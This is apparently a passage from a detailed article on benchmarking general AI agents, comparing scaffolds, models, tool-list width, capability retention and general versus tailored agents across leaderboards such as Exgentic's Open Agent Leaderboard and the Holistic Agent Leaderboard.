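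Another approach turns the benchmark into an agent. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes an assessor agent that hands out tasks and grades the answers through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. A developer who adds A2A support once can enter many assessments. This saves a lot of work, but developers must still support a required protocol, which is now A2A instead of MCP.

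### What translation can distort

Translating a benchmark can make it easier. Whoever writes the missing instructions for SWE-bench might advise the agent to reproduce the fault before editing anything. That is a strategy for repairing code, so a high score would partly reflect the writer's knowledge. The ICLR essay therefore proposes that settings provide only actions, observations, an explanation of how the setting works and documentation, with no hints about strategy. Documentation is hard to separate from hints, however. Telling the agent which folder contains the tests is documentation, but it also saves the agent a search that a less capable agent might fail.

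An unfamiliar format can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Smolagents can make several function calls in one piece of Python code, which is efficient when the calls don't depend on anyone's answer. In the airline setting, the model might write code that asks the customer to confirm a change and then updates the booking on the next line, without reading her reply. This mistake would be easier to avoid with a scaffold that makes one call at a time. The error would be real, but it would reflect how well the scaffold suits conversations more than how well the model understands the airline's policy.

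Stopping rules also matter. By default, Exgentic ends a session after 100 steps or 100 actions, so an agent that combines several commands in one action can do more than one that issues them separately. Finishing a session can also cause problems, as it did in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's ungraded airline runs.

Even when every agent gets the same translation, it may suit some scaffolds better than others. Testers can look for such effects by comparing an agent's results on a benchmark's original interface with its results on the translated one. Harbor's developers validate their adapters with similar comparisons. CUBE requires each benchmark to include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that should always solve them. Because the script uses no language model, a failure probably comes from the translation or the benchmark. This check can find a broken interface, but it can't detect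 instructions that help the agent too much.

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* notes that its scores may differ from those on the benchmarks' own leaderboards, partly because of the translation and partly because Exgentic's runs leave out the benchmark-specific prompts that some developers used for their published scores.

### The leaderboard in May 2026

Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard Data* lists the six benchmarks. AppWorld has personal-assistant tasks across applications such as email and payments, BrowseComp+ has difficult research questions, and SWE-bench has code repair tasks. The other three are the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-Bench.

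The leaderboard pairs five scaffolds with five models. The scaffolds are Claude Code, Smolagents, OpenAI Solo (a thin layer built on OpenAI's agent software), ReAct (which alternates reasoning with tool calls), and a version of ReAct that first shortlists relevant tools. The models are Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The published data has 150 rows, which matches the number of possible combinations of scaffold, model and benchmark.

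These were the top five configurations in May 2026. Success is the average over the six benchmarks, and cost is the average per task.

| Rank | Scaffold | Model | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| 2 | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| 3 | Smolagents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| 4 | ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
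| 5 | ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

The ranking is a snapshot of models that were already several months old. In August 2026, Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* page still listed the results as last updated on 18 May.

Claude Opus 4.5 did better in OpenAI's scaffold than in Claude Code, which its developer makes, so a buyer can't assume that a model works best with its developer's scaffold. The one-point difference between second and third place could easily be due to chance.

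### Model or scaffold?

The leaderboard's creators conclude that model choice is still the dominant factor, although the scaffold already makes a visible difference. The top five configurations show the scaffold's effect more clearly than the model's. With Claude Opus 4.5, success ranges from 62% to 73% depending on the scaffold. In the shortlisting scaffold, success is 62% with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. But these are the five best of 25 configurations, so they provide little evidence about the weaker models.

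How much the model seems to matter depends on which models are compared. If the leaderboard included only Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in one particular scaffold, the choice of model would appear to make no difference to success. Adding much weaker models would make that choice look far more important, and adding a badly designed scaffold would do the same for the choice of scaffold. The leaderboard's conclusion therefore applies only to the five models and five scaffolds on it.

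Wang (2026), in *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, analyzed 1,781 agent runs that Exgentic had made public and reached the opposite conclusion. Wang, writing for Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, used a regression to separate the effects of benchmark, model and scaffold. After accounting for the other two factors, the scaffold explained a further 5.3% of the variation in success, while the model explained only 0.7%. Compared with plain tool calls, Claude Code raised the chance of success by 28 percentage points and OpenAI Solo lowered it by 15.

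This is weak evidence against the leaderboard. The public runs had no official grades, so Wang had GPT-4.1 judge from each transcript whether the agent had succeeded, counting anything unverified as a failure. Such a judge may favour scaffolds whose transcripts show more checking. Wang suspects that a similar bias inflated Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score on SWE-bench, and treats that score as an upper limit.

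The runs were also unevenly spread. OpenAI Solo with Claude Opus 4.5, the leaderboard's winner, accounted for fewer than 20 of the 1,781 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 appeared only on AppWorld and SWE-bench, while GPT-4.1, which isn't on the leaderboard, appeared only on customer service. When models and benchmarks overlap so little, a regression can't easily separate their effects, and it doesn't attribute to the model any variation that the benchmark could also explain.

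One of Wang's most striking examples also seems to be a mistake. Wang reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code and 14% with plain tool calls. But by Wang's own counts, all 83 of the model's tool-calling runs were on AppWorld, so the comparison mixes two benchmarks. On AppWorld, the model scored 26% in Claude Code and 14% with plain tool calls.

Another of Wang's examples is more convincing. With Kimi K2.5 on AppWorld, the judge passed 11 of 12 runs in Smolagents but only 2 of 17 with plain tool calls. The samples are small and the agents may have had different tasks, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. AppWorld tasks often need many calls to different applications, and a model can combine these calls by writing code.

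The Holistic Agent Leaderboard offers a cleaner comparison on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of research papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% in the leaderboard's general scaffold and 42% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 78% in Claude Code, according to the page *Claude Code*. Also in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62%.

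Changing the scaffold therefore moved the score by up to 44 percentage points, and changing the model moved it by up to 36. These results cover only one benchmark and one company's models, but they show that the scaffold can matter as much as a generation or two of model progress. Buyers need to know which scaffold was used for each score, and a leaderboard that lists only the model's name omits this.

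### The gap for open-weight models

DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, were added to the leaderboard after its launch. They trailed the leading closed models by 18 to 29 percentage points on average but were competitive in some combinations.

Wang's figures suggest why an average might hide this. On SWE-bench, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 94% of its runs in Claude Code but only 29% with plain tool calls. The judge's grades are uncertain, but if the pattern is right, averaging over all five scaffolds partly measures how well a model copes with unsuitable ones. That is relevant to generality but matters less to a company that can choose the best scaffold for its model.

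The leaderboard's gap is also specific to these two models and these benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index, an average of 8 points, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That figure can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's gap, because points on the index aren't percentage points of success and Epoch AI tracks the best open-weight model at each date rather than two particular models.

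### Do six benchmarks sample enough settings?

Three of the leaderboard's six benchmarks come from τ²-Bench, so customer service and technical support make up half of the average. An agent that completes 80% of the tasks in each of those three and 50% in each of the others would average 65%. If the three counted as one setting, its average would be 57.5%.

Keeping τ-bench's airline, retail and telecom parts separate makes some sense, because agents don't do equally well in all three. In Wang's data, Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code succeeded in all 38 airline runs and 82% of the 34 retail runs, but only a third of the telecom runs, though there were just ten of those. Still, all three parts use a simulated customer, a written policy and database functions, so an agent that has mastered this format has an advantage in half the test.

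The leaderboard's creators chose six benchmarks that differ from one another, and they acknowledge that these don't cover everything a general agent will need. None of the six requires the agent to operate a graphical desktop with a mouse and keyboard, as OSWorld does. Exgentic can accept any set of tasks that a program can score. This excludes tasks that only a person can judge, such as writing a letter to an angry customer in the right tone.

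Lacoste and colleagues counted more than 300 agent benchmarks and expected the number to double by the end of 2026. They oppose settling on a small standard set because developers would fit their agents to it and scores would no longer reflect practical work. Four of the leaderboard's creators co-wrote this argument. Adding benchmarks would reduce that risk but wouldn't produce a representative sample, since researchers build benchmarks where tasks are easy to set up and score. CUBE covered only nine benchmarks in March 2026.

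A benchmark that covers many kinds of work may have only a few tasks of each kind. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, an average of just over two for each. Together, the tasks can show whether an agent copes with varied professional work, but there are far too few in any one sub-industry to measure how good it is there. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra is fourth with 42.6%, a difference of four tasks. The top four models also each ran in a different scaffold, so even a larger difference between them could be due to either the model or the scaffold.

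## How much capability does an agent keep as its range of tasks grows?

The Open Agent Leaderboard tests each agent on six benchmarks but gives it only one benchmark's tools at a time. When an agent is changing a flight, for example, it has the airline's tools but not those for the software tests. An agent working in an office might have tools for travel, email, code and web search at once, and would have to work out which ones each request needed.

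Capability retention measures how well an agent copes with that wider choice. It is the agent's performance in the wide condition divided by its performance in the narrow one:

R = P(wide) / P(narrow)

Suppose an agent completes 60% of a set of tasks when it has only the relevant tools, and 45% of the same tasks when it also has the tools for every other kind of work. Its retention is 45/60, or 0.75. A retention of 1 means the extra tools didn't change its overall completion rate, and a value above 1 means they raised it.

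The comparison is fair only if everything except the range stays fixed. If the tester adds harder tasks along with the new tools, the score will fall even if the agent does just as well on the old tasks. The model, the rest of the scaffold, and the budget of steps, tokens or money also have to stay the same. The budget matters because an agent with twice as many steps might recover from mistakes that would otherwise end its run.

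The way the model receives its tools also has to stay the same. In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 250 tasks with real tools. GPT-5 completed 68.1% of them with the minimum set of tools and 23.4% with more than 220, an apparent retention of 0.34. But GPT-5's interface accepted at most 128 tools, so for the longer list the researchers described the tools in the prompt and had the model write its calls as text. Switching to this format cut Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 62.4% to 15.1% with the same tools. GPT-5 did as well in the text format as in its usual one when it had few tools, so the format alone doesn't explain its drop, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of adding tools.

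### The same models with narrow and wide tool lists

General AgentBench compares the two conditions more directly. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) built it from 496 long tasks, drawn from seven benchmarks in four domains. Search tasks come from BrowseComp and WebVoyager, coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and tool-use tasks from τ²-Bench and MCP-Bench. Reasoning tasks come from MathHay, which scatters the figures for a calculation through long documents and requires no tools.

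In the narrow condition, each agent works on one benchmark with that benchmark's own setup. In the wide condition, it gets a single list of the tools from every domain. Each benchmark runs as a separate MCP server, and a host program passes each call to the server that provides the tool. All the servers stay on throughout, so a call to an irrelevant tool still returns a valid result. For example, an agent answering a question about the web can run a command in a code repository.

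Li and colleagues ran ten models from 2025 three times on each benchmark in each condition. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both conditions but lost a larger share of its score. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9% to 47.1%, a retention of 0.77, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 48.4% to 45.0%, a retention of 0.93.

The figure of 0.93 is probably too low, because the two averages behind it are weighted differently. The wide averages and most of the narrow ones weight the four domains equally, but the narrow averages for the two Claude models weight the seven benchmarks equally. If the domains are weighted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5's narrow average is 45.1% and its retention is 1.00. The table uses this weighting for every model.

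| Model | Narrow | Wide | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9% | 47.1% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.1% | 45.0% | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.1% | 39.1% | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 37.0% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-Next | 36.4% | 32.6% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4% | 32.4% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.5% | 30.9% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 30.5% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.9% | 29.7% | 0.90 |
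| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6% | 26.1% | 0.71 |

Li and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the strongest model overall in the wide condition, but their own averages put GPT-5 about two points ahead. (A plain average of the seven benchmarks would reverse the order, with 48.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45.9% for GPT-5.)

High retention alone is not enough reason to choose an agent. DeepSeek R1 keeps 90% of its narrow performance but ranks ninth of ten in the wide condition, because its narrow performance was already low. GPT-5 loses far more of its narrow performance but remains much more useful.

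Average retention can also hide large changes in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96.1% to 72.9% on MCP-Bench, but gains in search offset the loss. GPT-5 kept all of its 64.0% on MathHay but dropped from 60.0% to 32.0% on τ²-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest drop was on MathHay, from 61.3% to 24.0%. MathHay tasks need no tools, so a list of tools could only lower its score.

Retention is less reliable on a single benchmark, especially when the narrow score is low. GPT-OSS-120B fell four points on BrowseComp, from 8% to 4%, a retention of 0.50. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 also fell four points, from 40% to 36%, but its retention was 0.90. The samples are also small. With 50 tasks from τ²-Bench, the 95% confidence interval for a typical score is about 18 points wide, so only large changes on that benchmark are informative.

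The two conditions may not have used exactly the same tasks. Three models have a narrow score of 10.0% on BrowseComp, which no whole number of successes in three runs of 124 tasks would produce. A slightly different sample wouldn't explain losses as large as GPT-5's, but this possibility is another reason to ignore small differences in retention.

### When a longer tool list helps

Four models did better on WebVoyager with the wide list: both Claude models, Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 rose from 29.2% to 43.1%. The two Claude models also improved on BrowseComp, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 16.2% to 23.1%.

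Li and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. In one task, an agent had to identify a language model on the site Hugging Face. With ordinary web search, it refined its query over six turns and found the right name but only a superficial description. With the wide list, it used two tools from a different benchmark. It searched Hugging Face directly with the first, filtered the results, and retrieved the full technical details with the second.

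Lei and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Claude 4 Sonnet sent text where a data service required a true-or-false value. It gave up after the error when it had only the minimum set of tools. With more than 220 tools, it made the same mistake but then switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and finished the task.

A wide list therefore gives the agent both more ways to go wrong and more ways to succeed, and retention measures only the net effect. A low value might mean that the agent is easily distracted, or that the other domains contained nothing useful for its tasks.

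### What causes the losses

Li and colleagues counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash called tools from outside each benchmark's domain, to measure how often extra tools misled it. These calls made up about half of the total on WebVoyager and 40% on τ²-Bench, but only 13% on BrowseComp and between 5% and 9% on SWE-bench, MCP-Bench and Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues attribute the losses on WebVoyager and τ²-Bench to tool confusion. Where such calls were rare, they suggest that the length of the tool list caused the losses, since the model has to read every description even if it never uses the tool.

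They then tested the effect of length on the tool-use tasks by shortening the tool descriptions, then removing them entirely, and finally dropping tools that no successful run had used. This cut the tool list from 42,000 tokens to 24,000, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%. Length therefore seems to explain little of the loss on these tasks.

That leaves some of the results unexplained. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nearly half its score on Terminal-Bench (from 37.5% to 20.0%) while making few calls outside the domain. The shortening test didn't include coding tasks, and 24,000 tokens is still a long list, so length may matter more on coding tasks. Outside calls are also a crude measure of confusion, because they helped other models search.

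### More time and more attempts

An agent that loses performance in the wide condition might recover it with more computation. Li and colleagues tried this with five models. When an agent wanted to stop, an extra instruction told it to keep working until its record of the task reached a set length. Each length was a fresh run, and the results varied greatly:

| | 64,000 tokens | 80,000 | 96,000 | 112,000 | 128,000 |
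|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, search | 5.1% | 12.6% | 14.6% | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, coding | 13.9% | 23.1% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, search | 20.6% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool use | 48.9% | 33.8% | 32.9% | 32.4% | 30.3% |

Qwen3-235B benefited from longer runs up to a point, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse from the start. Individual tasks switched between success and failure as run length changed. Li and colleagues think the growing record interferes with the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent abandons correct answers. Chance also plays a part, because a fresh run may take a different route. The researchers tried having the agent summarise its progress before each turn, and separately gave it feedback from GPT-5. The feedback raised most scores, but performance still fell in the longest runs with either method.

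The other approach was to run each task several times. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by roughly half, on average. But outside a test there is no answer key, so the agent has to pick an attempt without knowing which one is right. On coding tasks, Qwen3-235B succeeded 22.5% of the time with one attempt, and at least one of four attempts was correct on 40.0% of tasks. A majority vote among the four was correct on only 30.3%, below the 36.2% the model achieved with one attempt in the narrow condition.

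Repeated attempts worked better for DeepSeek V3.2 in search. Its majority vote over four attempts reached 34.6%, the same as its narrow score, so extra computation sometimes makes up for a wide list. But a fair comparison would allow the same number of attempts in both conditions, so this result doesn't show that the model's retention was 1.

### From two points to a curve

Testing an agent under only two conditions doesn't show how its performance changes between them. Suppose an agent scores 60% with 10 tools and 45% with 500. Its score may fall a little with each added tool, or it may hold steady until 400 tools and then drop sharply. A company with 100 tools would want to know which. Performance can also rise before it falls, as it did for two of the models that Lei and colleagues tested at three widths.

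| Model | Minimum tools | More than 220 tools | More than 550 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's retention fell from 1.00 at 220 tools to 0.71 at 550, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 1.19 to 0.71. A tester who stopped at 220 tools would have missed these drops.

Researchers can test more sizes of task range if they check only whether a model picks the right item from a list. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) takes this approach with skills, which are written procedures that an agent can consult when a task calls for them. It tested nine library sizes, from 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy stayed fairly high in small libraries and then dropped steeply as they grew. The fitted accuracy curve fell to half its maximum at about 84 skills for GPT-4o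 and 92 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Both models are from 2024, so these thresholds are weak evidence about current models.

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in more recent models. It tested agents in Claude Code with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, only one of which was relevant. Most of the drop in performance came between 1 and 10 skills, especially for weaker models, and performance changed little from 10 to 30. These results don't rule out a steep drop with more than 30 skills.

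Some experiments find almost no loss as the number of tools grows. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 performed about as well with 10 tools as with the most they could accept (128 for GPT-4.1 and 50 for Qwen3). The extra tools were chosen at random, so few of them would have looked like the right one. By contrast, *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites a study by Kate and colleagues in which performance fell by between 7% and 85% with lists of 49 to 741 tools.

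With results this varied, the number of tools is a poor measure of how wide a condition is. Ten tools for booking flights could confuse an agent more than a hundred tools for unrelated jobs. *SkillCoach* (2026) tests libraries of up to 50,000 skills and summarises the whole curve with a "degradation boundary", the first library size at which selection accuracy (measured by F1, which falls when the agent picks wrong skills or misses right ones) has dropped by at least 0.10 and doesn't recover at any larger size tested. This boundary is easier to interpret than a single ratio, but it still depends on how similar the extra skills are to the right one.

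The experiments agree more about where the losses arise. *JTPRO* (2026) compares lists of 500 and 1,000 tools and finds that with the longer list, models mainly get worse at choosing the right tool. Once they have it, they still fill in its details well. Often the model doesn't choose anything. Han and colleagues found that agents with larger libraries usually failed by opening no skill and rarely opened the wrong one. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of requests on which a model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew.

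All these experiments increase the number of tools or skills. To plot capability against the range of work, a tester would have to add whole domains one at a time and repeat the original tasks after each addition. The tester would also need to vary the order, since a web-search domain might help with tasks that a second booking system would make harder.

### Shortlisting tools

If an agent struggles to choose from a long list of tools, its scaffold can shorten the list. This is called tool shortlisting. The scaffold compares the request with each tool's description and shows the model only the closest matches. A common method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and ranks the tools by how similar their embeddings are to that of the request. Nobody has to choose the tools for each setting, so the agent can remain general.

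On the Open Agent Leaderboard, shortlisting improved the performance of every model tested and made some failing configurations usable. The announcement doesn't include the size of the gains. Some of those configurations may have failed because of hard limits, such as the cap of 128 tools on OpenAI's models. If so, shortlisting removed a technical obstacle but didn't necessarily help the model choose between tools.

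Lei and colleagues got much worse results from it. They had each model describe the servers it expected to need, then loaded the five whose descriptions matched best. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell to 40.3%, from 62.4% with more than 220 tools available, and DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 52.1% to 39.8%. Only GPT-5 improved, from 23.4% to 45.0%, because with the shorter list it could call tools in its normal way again.

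These losses probably occur because an agent can't use a tool that the shortlist leaves out. If a task needs three tools and each has an independent 90% chance of making the list, all three will be there only 73% of the time. An agent that has to predict its needs at the start also can't change course the way Claude 4 Sonnet did when the data service rejected its request. Letting the agent search for more tools during the task would reduce this problem.

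A longer shortlist makes omissions less likely but brings back the original difficulty. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that lists of 100 items almost always contained something relevant, but models were 10 to 16 percentage points less accurate with them than with lists of 10, and used ten times as many tokens. The paper also warns against judging a shortlist by whether it contains anything relevant. For example, if four of an agent's 58 tools are relevant, a random selection of 20 would include at least one of the four 83% of the time, but all four only about 1% of the time.

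Better descriptions can help both the shortlisting method and the model. A name and one line of text may not be enough to identify the right item. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study of libraries with about 80,000 skills, where selecting well required searching the skills' full text. When Han and colleagues gave models a skill's full text from the start, models that had often overlooked the skill used it more, but they didn't follow its procedure more faithfully. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) trains a model to rewrite the descriptions. With up to 150 additional tools, the rewritten descriptions reduced the loss in performance by 29%.

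### When the work itself becomes more varied

Testers need many kinds of task, and a separate score for each, to show how an agent does as its work becomes more varied. Capability retention can't show this because it compares results on the same tasks. In *OmniaBench*, Shen, Fu, Xin and colleagues (2026) built tasks for 354 narrow domains, from consumer apps to specialist business software, and tested 22 models on 644 of the harder tasks in June and July 2026. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

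The tasks take four forms. In 354 of them, the agent talks to a simulated user over several turns. In another 200, it receives the whole request at once. A further 60 involve scheduling, allocation or optimisation, and 30 require a complex procedure with branches and repeated steps.

| Model | Conversations | Single requests | Scheduling and optimisation | Complex procedures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
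| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | 60.5% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.8% | 69.0% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.8% | 64.5% | 38.3% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 54.8% | 27.5% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 42.7% |

GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro have identical scores on conversations, but on single requests Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro scores less than half as much as either of the others. A tester who used only conversations would have rated the three equally capable. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 have almost the same overall score, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39 of the 60 scheduling and optimisation tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 16, a gap too large to be chance. The differences on complex procedures are less reliable because there are only 30 tasks of that kind.

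The pattern changes when Shen and colleagues group the same tasks by intended user. GLM-5.2 then scores about the same on all three groups, with 57.3% on business tasks, 55.8% on consumer tasks and 57.6% on general employee tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 varies more, scoring about 60% on business and consumer tasks but 48.1% on general employee tasks, although it varies much less than GLM-5.2 across the four forms.

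Tool choice seems to matter less here than in General AgentBench. Shen and colleagues classified the errors of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attributed 36.7% to poor planning, 16.5% to broken constraints, and 31% to failures such as giving up too early or not checking the work. Direct mistakes with tools were much rarer. Each task came with 59 tools on average, all from the same environment, so there was less opportunity for the confusion between domains that Li and colleagues observed.

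Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) extends the range to physical work, though only in simulation. The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, pouring water through a coffee filter and loading a dishwasher. The models practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code they had written, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

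GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. It succeeded every time at playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It also succeeded every time at walking to a goal without moving any packages, as did every other model. Those four tasks account for 40 of its successes, and it succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six. Together, the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

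These results depend on how the model controls the robot as well as on the model itself. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

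## Do general agents match agents built for one job?

Published comparisons have reached different results. In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that tailored scaffolds usually beat a general one. In 2026, the Open Agent Leaderboard reported that general agents matched or beat the best specialised systems on most of its benchmarks. The two comparisons control for different factors. A general agent with a new model can beat a tailored agent with an old one even if tailoring still helps.

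### One general scaffold against two tailored ones

The 2025 test, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, included 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The benchmarks covered web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service. For most of them, the team used a scaffold that earlier researchers had built for that kind of task. The team also wrote a general scaffold and ran it on three of the benchmarks with the same models.

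The general scaffold can search the web, run Python and shell commands, edit files and use a vision model to analyze images. It makes a new plan every four steps and stops after 200 steps. The team changed little between benchmarks, adding only things like instructions on how to format answers.

Results from only two of the three benchmarks are usable, because the tailored scaffold for τ-bench contained leaked test tasks. Three of the nine models ran at two levels of reasoning effort, so each of the two benchmarks has 12 comparisons. On the 45 paper-reproduction tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, the tailored scaffold CORE-Agent won 9 of the 12. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, the tailored SWE-Agent won 11.

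These comparisons hold the model fixed, which is their main strength. The software result is also unlikely to be luck. If two scaffolds were equally good, one of them would win at least 11 of 12 comparisons less than 1% of the time. One would win at least 9 about 15% of the time, so CORE-Agent's 9 wins are weaker evidence. In the paper's table of scores, CORE-Agent wins 10 if both scaffolds use the January 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. The count of 9 seems to come from comparing that version in one scaffold with a later version in the other.

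The paper calls the loss of accuracy from using the general scaffold substantial. On CORE-Bench Hard, the 12 scores average 26.5% for CORE-Agent and 21.7% for the general scaffold, a gap of about 5 percentage points.

The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, including all 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. Its cost advantage on software repairs is less certain because the team calculated SWE-Agent's costs without the discount it gets for reusing earlier text (caching).

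### A better general scaffold

The test had only one general scaffold, and a better one soon reversed the result for several models. The leaderboard's team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025, after the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted runs that used Claude Code. Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by 36 points with Claude Opus 4.5, 18 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13 with Claude Sonnet 4, but lost by 9 with Claude Opus 4.1.

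Claude Code is not fully general, since Anthropic built it for programming and CORE-Bench tasks mostly involve running code. But unlike CORE-Agent, it was not built for CORE-Bench. With Claude Opus 4.5, the team's own general scaffold scored 9 points below CORE-Agent and 44 below Claude Code, so switching to another general scaffold made more difference than switching to the tailored one.

Carlini also found grading errors. After the team corrected them by hand, Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. The same errors may have affected the original 12 comparisons. Some of the errors penalised valid solutions that the benchmark's designers had not expected, so they may not have affected both scaffolds equally.

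*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a corrected, 39-task version of the benchmark. It ran each of three models in CORE-Agent, in the model developer's own coding scaffold (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI), and in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent (tailored) | Developer's coding scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
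| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent, the tailored scaffold, produced both the best score and the worst. It solved three more tasks than the general scaffold with Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's reasoning settings differed between the two. With GPT-5.4, it solved 17 fewer tasks than Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting, a gap too large to be due to chance.

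Two patterns in the logs may explain why GPT-5.4 did so badly. In CORE-Agent it read answers off images of figures in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across all the models, reading answers off figures worked 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the original code. CORE-Agent also led models to rewrite broken code more often, whereas with Codex CLI they usually repaired the specific fault. Repairs succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%.

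### Mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent

The 2026 essay in ICLR Blogposts argues that small general agents achieve most of what large specialised ones do, for much less money. In one of its two cases, software repair on SWE-bench Verified, the specialised SWE-agent solved 67% of the tasks at about $2.50 each, and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent solved 65% at $0.37 each. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.

With 500 tasks, a difference of two points could easily be luck, so the agents were about equally successful. The difference in cost is too large to dismiss as luck. But mini-SWE-agent is also a software agent, though it gives the model little more than a command line. The comparison therefore shows that an elaborate scaffold added little for this model, but not that an agent built for any kind of work can match one built for software.

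This also helps explain why SWE-Agent did so well in the 2025 test. It was compared with a scaffold that had a web browser, a search engine and a vision tool, none of which a software repair normally needs. Mini-SWE-agent has since become a standard way to compare models. SWE-bench's maintainers used it for every model in their latest official run, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026).

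The essay's figures for code size are less reliable than its scores. It lists mini-SWE-agent at 131 lines of code, but that is the length of one file. Willison puts the whole program at about 9,000 lines. The essay's figure for its other general agent, 358 lines, is also for a single file.

### Asta v0 and ReAct

The essay's other case comes from AstaBench, a suite of 11 benchmarks for scientific research from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Asta v0, Ai2's specialised agent, scored 53% at $3.40 per problem, and a short ReAct scaffold scored 44% at $0.31. But ReAct ran on GPT-5, while Asta v0 passes each problem to one of five specialised helpers, which between them use five older models, according to Ai2's *AstaBench* announcement.

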